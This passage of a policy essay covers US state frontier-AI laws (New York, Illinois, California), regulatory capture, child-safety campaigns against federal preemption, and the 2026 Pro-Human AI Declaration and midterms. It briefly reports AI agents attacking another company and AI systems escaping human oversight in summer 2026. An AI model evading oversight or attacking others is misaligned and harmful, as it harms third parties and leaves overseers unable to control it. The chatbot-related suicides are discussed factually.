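| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Probably over $1 billion |
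| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Every year | None among the main duties | Every year from 2028 |

WTOP News gives the Illinois damage threshold as $1 million, which is almost certainly an error, because the bill copies the other two laws. WTOP also reports that New York requires a single audit when a company becomes large enough, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) does not list an audit among the main requirements.

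Hochul's announcement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, says that the law builds on California's and creates a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. In the same announcement, Bores called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country and said that its supporters had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe it out. His claim is defensible in comparison with California's law, since New York kept a faster incident-reporting requirement and added a dedicated oversight office. But the law was much weaker than the bill he had passed in June, and the amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register with the new office by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

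Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Representatives of Anthropic, which had supported the bill, attended the signing. From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. They must publish a summary and send the full report to the state. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements. This is a fair criticism when a framework is vague, though it could equally be a reason for the state to demand clearer frameworks.

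The argument for the law had also changed since 2024. Daniel Didech, its sponsor in the Illinois House, said the harms were no longer theoretical. He cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. However, a shooting that a chatbot merely inspired would not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, which Illinois followed closely.

Laws in just three states could help establish a national norm, because the same few companies have to comply in all three and lawmakers estimate that these states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer that prepares a framework for California has little reason not to use it in other states.

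### California's auditor laws

California returned to audits in September 2026 with two laws by other legislators. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. They may not assess their own earlier work or have an interest in the client that would impair their objectivity. SB 813, by Jerry McNerney, lets the state give "independent verification organisations" a further, voluntary credential.

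Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but a developer that gets one may reduce its legal liability for harm. The two laws still let developers assess themselves, although Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry should not "simply grade its own homework".

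Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. In 2024, OpenAI had argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. Its support for the auditor laws suggests that it can accept state rules that place few demands on developers, though it may also have changed its mind after its own agents attacked another company over the summer.

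On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and of a "kill switch" that the government would verify. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

### Do developers support rules that entrench them?

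The companies that critics said SB 1047 would entrench mostly opposed it. The criticism reflected a common suspicion that developers who support regulation are usually Yandle's bootleggers, who expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. After OpenAI came out against the bill, the 2024 blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* challenged people who had predicted a permanent monopoly for OpenAI and other large firms to withdraw the claim.

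A company's support for a bill is not enough to show whether the company has captured the legislature. Better evidence is who bears the costs, who asked for each change and whom it helped, and whether the bill requires the company to do anything it was not already doing. The company's support is also more credible if it continues after legislators add an expensive requirement.

Judging by its costs, SB 53 does not look like an attempt to suppress start-ups. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but its public report on a model only has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Legislators also raised the threshold fivefold during the debate, which exempted more small developers from the main duties, whereas a large company trying to burden its smaller rivals would have wanted a lower threshold.

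The evidence on Anthropic's other possible advantage is less clear. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Its framework also scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, so complying probably requires fewer changes from Anthropic than from a large rival with weaker procedures. Anthropic gave a public-spirited reason too, warning in the letter that without the law developers would face growing pressure to cut back on safety to compete. Either motive would lead Anthropic to support SB 53, so its support is not evidence for one over the other.

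Illinois's law is a better test of whether Anthropic's support reflects real agreement, because it makes the company pay for an annual audit and accept an outsider's judgement. Anthropic supported it anyway, which is some evidence that the agreement is real. A sceptic could answer that a company confident of passing an audit would benefit if its competitors failed.

The record of changes to SB 53 suggests that any capture came through the bill's opponents rather than its supporters. Legislators made the cuts for the opponents, and most of the cuts reduced the obligations of every covered developer. The committee does not say who asked for each cut, so the letters behind them would be worth reading. But an industry can clearly oppose a bill, have legislators remove the expensive parts, and then comfortably accept the rest. This is harder to notice than self-interested support for a bill, because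 the companies that benefit never have to endorse anything.

SB 813 deserves more suspicion because it offers developers a possible reduction in liability without requiring anything of them, and the benefit is worth most to companies that can afford a good audit. If a start-up and a large developer face similar lawsuits, the large one may have a certificate to show the court. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that it would accept rules that constrain it. Support for a law that makes the audits compulsory would be stronger evidence. The rules on auditors' independence make capture less likely, but developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in accounting, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The certificate will be more credible if verification organisations sometimes fail a large client.

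## Child safety and the fight over federal preemption

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because a federal law can displace state laws on the same subject. This is called preemption. In the summer of 2025 the Senate came close to imposing a five-year ban on state AI regulation. Most of the groups that prevented this had never campaigned about catastrophic risks from AI. Many wanted to protect children, and unlike people campaigning about extinction, they could name children they believed AI had harmed.

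### Two deaths and the response

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product, so Garcia could rely on product liability law. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided who was responsible.

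Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* calls it the first wrongful-death case against the company. OpenAI denies responsibility. Three weeks after the lawsuit, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about their sons.

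The companies changed their products within weeks of the hearing. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September, and in October Character.AI said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat. New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed another, SB 243, in October. That same month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal ban on companion chatbots for minors.

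California passed its first frontier AI law in the same session, which allows a comparison of speed.

| | Companion chatbots | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | Legislators introduce SB 1047 |
| Autumn 2024 | Garcia sues | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Legislators introduce SB 243 | Legislators introduce SB 53 |
| Signed | 13 October 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
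| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

The law with identified victims did not pass any faster. This is partly because bills in the same session share a calendar, but it is still evidence against the idea that victims speed up legislation. The victims had more effect on the companies, which acted before any California law required them to, and on Congress, which held a hearing three weeks after the Raines sued.

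Victims also did not secure the strictest law proposed. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met basic safety requirements. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Newsom said the bill might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots at all. He had similarly rejected SB 1047 before signing the milder SB 53.

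### A ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the clause was there. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, first proposed to enforce the ban by cutting off states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that under a later version, those states would lose access only to a new $500 million fund.

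The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium because they wanted one predictable set of rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). Their complaint about the number of state laws has some basis. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But the moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

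The opponents had little in common except laws they wanted to keep. The child-protection group NCOSE, in *Victory! Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down*, worried about apps that make fake nude images, chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, and losing a Texas law that makes pornography sites check users' ages. Unions wanted states to be able to limit automation. Civil rights groups wanted to keep protections against discriminatory software in hiring and housing, and songwriters wanted control over copies of their voices. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents.

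A coalition of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to let states protect their residents from AI. Seventeen Republican governors made the same request, while also praising Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that her state had just passed a law to protect children from harms involving AI, and that its legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years.

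Some conservatives objected to the moratorium for reasons beyond the loss of state power. Steve Bannon did not want technology companies to go unregulated for a decade, and one of his colleagues called it blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human one. AI safety groups such as Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) had a separate reason to oppose the moratorium: it would have blocked New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, both then pending.

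This was the simplest kind of incompletely theorised agreement, because its members only had to oppose something. In *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

### Why the child-safety exception failed

On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, announced a compromise with Cruz and said she was "pleased" with it, according to News From The States. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of people's voices and images. If the exception had satisfied child-safety groups and musicians, the remaining opponents would have lost their most influential Republican ally.

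But even a law in an exempt category could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. For example, a law requiring companion chatbots to remind children that they are not talking to a human would fall into an exempt category because it protects children. However, only AI companies would have to obey it, so they could argue that it burdens AI disproportionately and that the moratorium still blocks it. The exception would therefore give weaker protection to laws that targeted chatbots more narrowly.

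LawAI published a similar analysis that night. It thought the text would probably fail to protect even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which guards musicians' voices and which Blackburn wanted to save. That reading was uncertain, and LawAI conceded that judges often struggle with qualifying phrases at the end of a list. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that it merely named some of the generally applicable laws that the moratorium exempted anyway. But if a state had to go to court to find out whether its law was exempt, it might have waited years for a ruling.

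The following day the coalition passed the analysis around the Senate. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects statements from more than twenty opponents, including a joint one from over 130 organisations, and many make the same point about the burden test. The deal was meant to satisfy child-safety groups and needed the support of at least one, but Common Sense Media also complained that the senators had written the exception without consulting it.

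That night Blackburn withdrew her support. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* quotes her statement that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". At about 4.30am on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

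The vote count makes the victory look easier than it was. Cruz had given up by then and backed the amendment himself, and NCOSE called the result a narrow escape. Nobody can be sure who changed Blackburn's mind. NCOSE points to its own legal analysis and the press coverage, while Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives much of the credit to AI safety groups. The article also reports that Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis called her office.

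Transformer doubts that the vote was a victory for AI safety in the narrower sense. Blackburn had accepted the moratorium when she thought children and musicians were exempt, and withdrew her support only when she learned that they probably were not. Transformer bets that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks. This is a guess, but the events support it. The exception failed because of its wording, which a competent drafter could fix.

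Most opponents of the moratorium talked about the laws it would cancel, and legislators like Paxton had their own laws to defend. The deaths of particular children explain less of the opposition than one might expect, since the Raines had not yet sued.

### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption in November 2025, through the annual defence bill. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (NAAG, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). The attempt failed in December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes the defeat to the same alliance, which it says stayed together because the proposal still lacked a meaningful federal standard.

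On 11 December Trump issued an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also promised Congress a preemption proposal that would exempt state laws on children's online safety, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. This second child-safety exception applied to the future proposal and did not bind the task force.

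A child-safety label soon proved to be little protection for a bill in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for frontier models and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use. It passed a House committee without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

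Federal pressure also helped weaken a state law without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a claim that federal rules already overrode laws like Colorado's.

Congress moved towards offering a federal standard in return for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

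The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among its sponsors, was narrower. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's duties for developers, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Under the bill, states could not add duties for developers on transparency about risks, audits or incidents, but state protections for minors were expressly kept.

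This third exception was much better written than the one in 2025, because it preserved children's protections without subjecting them to a burden test. It also divided the issues roughly where Transformer had predicted the coalition would split. Child-safety groups could keep their state laws, while people worried about catastrophic risks would have to accept whatever Congress gave them. That could still be a good bargain if the federal duties were strong, since California's law requires no audits and a federal law would cover every state.

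Democrats won the House in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A floor would make the child-safety exception less important, since a stricter state law on any of these subjects could remain in force. It would also give the industry much less of the uniformity it wanted.

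Even opponents of broad preemption see some appeal in treating child safety separately from catastrophic risk. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia said that states should keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Yet he also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which covers both child safety and catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no preemption law.

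Child-safety campaigners had not got the federal law they wanted either. Sen. Marsha Blackburn had said in 2025 that she could accept preemption once Congress passed measures such as her Kids Online Safety Act. In June 2026 the House passed a weaker bill that lacked her proposal's duty of care, a requirement that companies take reasonable steps against harm. A statement from her office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability".

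### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Britain has gone further in turning concern about children into a general law, but it took much longer. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. Her father, Ian, discovered that social media had shown her a lot of material about depression and self-harm, and he went public in January 2019. In September 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of on-line content" had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

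The inquest helped to shift attention from harmful posts to the systems that recommended them. The Act makes companies assess the risks their services pose, particularly to children, and take proportionate steps to reduce them, whereas a law about individual posts would have needed a list of forbidden material. The regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice and can fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Ministers can add offences to the Act's priority list without a new Act of Parliament.

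The government had published a strategy on internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly died, so her death alone did not produce this framework. Her family's campaign probably did more to sustain work on the law under four prime ministers than to start it. Public support for child safety has since also helped the Act survive, despite a petition for repeal with more than half a million signatures.

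The framework only partly covered AI. In November 2024 Ofcom said the Act covered chatbots that let users share content with one another, searched several websites, or could produce pornography. A companion chatbot that only talked to one child could fall outside all three categories, even though it might pose much the same danger. The government moved to close this gap in 2026, after the scandal over sexual images made with Grok.

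The British law expanded from social media to chatbots, as supporters of starting with narrow harms would hope, though the harms it covers remain similar. It may require a chatbot provider to keep illegal material away from users, but it does not require a frontier developer to test whether its model could escape human control. Such testing would have been a matter for Britain's stalled AI bill.

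### What a chatbot law shares with a frontier law

California's two laws of 2025 show which duties could carry over from children's safety to catastrophic risk.

| Duty | SB 243, companion chatbots | SB 53, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan | How the chatbot responds to users at risk of suicide or self-harm | How the developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Testing | No general duty to test before release | Large developers must report their risk assessments for new models |
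| Reports to the state | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Individual safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| Duties based on age | Break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | None |
| Telling users they are talking to AI | If they might otherwise be misled | None |
| Who can enforce it | People injured by a violation | The attorney general |

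Incident reporting is fairly easy to extend to other kinds of incident, because a state office that receives reports about chatbots already has a form, a deadline and people who read them. Utah's bill would have required safety incidents to be reported to a single office within 15 days. SB 243 offers less to build on, because a yearly total doesn't show what went wrong in a particular case.

A company can use the same procedure to test a model for sexual conversations with minors and for help with a biological weapon. It decides in advance what would count as failure, tests the model before release and lets an outsider check the result. The tests themselves are completely different, however, and need different experts. SB 243 doesn't establish this procedure, though the vetoed AB 1064 might have.

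Age checks do not help against catastrophic risk, because a model that can help make a weapon is dangerous whatever the user's age. SB 243 applies its special duties only when a company knows that the user is a minor, while Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill would require companies to check. Such checks could also divide the coalition of 2025. NCOSE wanted to save a Texas law that requires them, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also opposed the moratorium, has long fought age verification as a threat to privacy.

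### Do narrow harms lead to wider safeguards?

The strongest evidence that they do is indirect. By defeating the moratorium, child-safety groups helped preserve the states' power to regulate AI, and California used that power to pass SB 53 three months later. New York and Illinois followed. These groups did not have to believe in catastrophic risk for this to happen, though Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction also supported SB 53.

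Some conservatives have widened their demands too. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). But Bannon had already signed the call to prohibit superintelligence the previous October, and many of his allies have religious or economic objections to AI, so the letter doesn't show that concern about children led them to these wider demands.

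There is weaker evidence that chatbot laws grow into frontier AI laws. Chatbot laws have so far produced little of the testing that a frontier law needs, and Britain's broad framework is far from covering catastrophic risk. A Utah bill that combined both subjects failed, and members of Congress have usually protected child safety laws by separating them from other AI laws. Focusing on narrow harms seems to help the coalition most when someone threatens to take power away from every regulator at once. Children's groups have much less reason to stay in the coalition when lawmakers can deal with each harm separately.

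### Using the families' stories

Campaigners who hope to turn concern about children into laws on catastrophic risk also face the moral objection that they may be exploiting the families. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using stories like Adam Raine's to create public demand for wider AI policy. They write that the idea of a child dying this way "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They also think such stories make people overestimate how common these deaths are, and recommend telling them "regardless of how common they may be". A bereaved parent could reasonably object to both remarks.

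Using a death to argue for a law isn't exploitative in itself. Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and Ian Russell chose to speak publicly, and Russell campaigned for a law that went far beyond the sites his daughter had used. Whether a campaign is exploitative seems to depend on whether the family agreed to this particular use of the story and whether the proposed law addresses what happened to their child. A demand for chatbot testing could meet both conditions, but a campaign that opened with Adam Raine's death and then demanded tests for biological weapons risks would fail the second, even if the tests were a good idea.

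Detailed coverage of a suicide can also contribute to further deaths, so media guidelines ask journalists to leave out many of the details that make a story vivid. A campaign that chooses stories for their emotional force has an incentive to include those details.

The coalition against the moratorium combined its causes more honestly. Common Sense Media, Encode AI and NCOSE signed a joint letter in their own names, and a statement from Common Sense Media and its allies raised both sexualised AI companions and whistleblower protections. The groups could ask for action on both without presenting a child's death as an argument for protecting whistleblowers.

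## The cross-party pro-human coalition and the 2026 US elections

The groups that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws only had to agree that they opposed it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to get many of them to agree on goals as well, which led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its signatories range from Steve Bannon to the Progressive Democrats of America. The midterm elections that November were a rough test of whether such agreement can influence politicians, though AI money and a Democratic wave make the results hard to interpret.

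### A closed meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Nguyen puts the meeting in early January, but FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a page with the draft text and participants' biographies, gives the dates as 26 to 28 January.

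The page lists staff of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the American Civil Liberties Union. It also lists people from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, PauseAI's American branch and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the country's main union federation. Other names include Megan Garcia, whose son died after using a chatbot, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

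FLI deliberately kept the AI industry out of the New Orleans event. Its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, told Nguyen that companies' size and funding had let their views dominate other events. FLI had involved the industry in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed its 23 principles for AI research. The New Orleans participants' page does list Connor Leahy, chief executive of the small developer Conjecture, but nobody from a leading laboratory.

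Developers had no chance to soften the Declaration's wording in New Orleans, which was an advantage over Europe's code of practice, where they had their own workshops with the drafters. But the Declaration commits none of the companies that would have to change. The trade-off was the opposite for the 2023 extinction statement, which chief executives could sign because it required nothing of them.

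According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the participants wrote the text at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it but missed the meeting. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, was surprised by how quickly the group agreed. Ninety-four per cent of those present approved even the least popular position. FLI had chosen the guests, so that figure is weak evidence of what the wider public, or even other campaigners, think.

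### How 33 principles got so many signatures

FLI published the Declaration on 4 March 2026, with 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. The New Orleans draft had 34 entries only because it listed one principle, on honesty about what AI systems can do, under two headings.

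*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 people and 313 organisations, even though, by the earlier calculation on length and breadth, a text this long should lose many signatories. They include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead AI work at Microsoft, so the industry was not entirely absent.

Part of the explanation is that signatories to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) only "agree with the spirit" of its principles, as stated just before the first one, so a group can sign without accepting every clause. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, for example, endorsed the spirit of the principles and the five headings, then attached its own statement with eight policies for workers. FLI at first named the AFL-CIO itself as a signatory and had to correct this, because the institute is a separate body.

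Most groups could also find something in the Declaration that they already wanted. The table matches its principles to groups by their usual concerns, and each row ends with a question the Declaration leaves open.

| Group | Principles likely to appeal | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Broad sharing of AI's benefits, and democratic support for major changes to work | Whether workers can bargain over automation |
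| Churches | Protection of family and faith communities, and no legal personhood for AI | Whether adults should have AI companions at all |
| Conservatives | Freedom of speech and religion, and no bailouts for AI companies | Whether Washington or the states should regulate |
| Progressives | No AI monopolies, control over personal data, and liability for developers | Whether to share the wealth through taxes, wages or public ownership |
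| AI safety groups | Off-switches, no self-replicating systems, and no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Who decides that scientists agree |

AI safety groups probably gained the most from the bundle. The principle on superintelligence repeats the demand of FLI's 2025 statement almost word for word, so a teachers' union that joined out of concern for children also endorsed a ban on superintelligence, at least in spirit. The Declaration also asks separately for chatbots to be tested for effects such as suicidal thoughts before release, and for highly autonomous systems to be reviewed before anyone develops them. Campaigners therefore do not have to rely on a chatbot testing law later expanding to cover autonomous systems.

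The principles' omissions are also informative. The text covers privacy but does not mention discrimination, the main concern of many groups that use the rights frame. It leaves out data centres, copyright and competition with China. Allen remembered quick agreement that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the published text bars AI only from controlling weapons of mass destruction. The drafters may have thought some of these subjects minor, but Bannon and a progressive Democrat would be expected to disagree about race, trade with China and the military.

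Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80 per cent preferred human control with strong oversight, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The margin partly reflects FLI's wording, since a developer would have described the second option as quicker cures and economic growth.

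### Whether the groups acted together

Signing a declaration is easy. Weingarten saw this one as a way for political opponents to coordinate pressure on lawmakers, which requires the signatories to act after signing.

The most formal successor is the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which works on control over personal data. Its five programmes cover policy, the design of AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, messaging, and markets. The steering committee consists of FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, the research institute Mila and a group called Ergo Impact. It includes no union or church, so the coalition looks more like an alliance of funders and experts than the group in New Orleans did.

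FLI brought the wider group back together for a "Pro-Human Assembly" on 15 September. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) previewed it the day before. The announced speakers included Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic over safety fears. Garcia, who was also due to speak, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good law on children's online safety. Blackburn had considered such a trade in 2025.

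A joint letter to the Senate's leaders, dated the next day and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), went much further than the Declaration. The signatories asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states pass stricter ones. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a progressive one, signed both documents, so they had agreed on the disputed question of state and federal power, which the Declaration left out.

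Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, better known for work on children and household products, signed the letter, which states that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Extra rules on children's chatbots appear near the end, among other measures deserving attention. In 2025, groups like these had mostly talked about the laws a moratorium would cancel. The letter attributes the change in framing to AI systems escaping human oversight that summer and whistleblowers coming forward.

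In November, some of the same groups went to court. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five developers in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing and releasing new models. The groups' main claim is that the companies are causing a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety.

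The suit tries to find a legal basis for the risk frame in old law. It may run into the other obstacle, because California law normally lets private parties sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. Heat Initiative can point to children whom chatbots have harmed, but stopping all frontier development is a large remedy for that injury. It is too early to know whether a judge will accept the argument.

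The groups acted together, but in smaller combinations than the full list of signatories. A signatory could stay on the list without joining any of these efforts.

Other campaigners pressured candidates directly. On 7 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI rules, had sent a letter warning politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. The same day, Curi (2026) described in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* how a similarly named super PAC was targeting politicians of both parties who had the AI industry's support. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot donate to candidates. FLI could not have run such a campaign, because American law bars charities of its type from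 campaigning for or against candidates.

Guardrails Alliance was small, but two candidates it opposed lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that it spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana. Two races are too few to show that the money made the difference, particularly in a year when Republicans did badly.

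### Opposition to data centres

The largest public movement against the AI industry in 2026 opposed data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. A big data centre can use as much electricity as a city. People living nearby commonly complain about electricity bills, water use, noise, lost farmland and tax breaks for wealthy companies.

In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A syndicated report in NDTV Profit says that 43 cities voted for restrictions. The figures may differ because one counts measures and the other counts places. These results do not measure national opinion, since campaigners tend to get such questions onto the ballot where opposition is already strong.

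Candidates for higher office also took up the cause. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) credits unease about data centres with helping Gina Hinojosa win the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown win back a Senate seat in Ohio. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points.

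It is much less clear that these voters support AI safety rules. A town that objects to a data centre can get everything it wants if the company builds elsewhere or pays for its own power station, but neither outcome makes a model safer. Likewise, a developer could comply with the strictest testing law and still drain the local reservoir. Support for the two causes can diverge even within the pro-human coalition, because construction unions often welcome data centres as a source of work. That may be one reason the Declaration doesn't mention data centres.

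The case for a deeper connection is based on a shared feeling of powerlessness. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety campaigners need these allies, since their protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people. It quotes Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First as saying that people who talk about immediate problems may also believe in "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

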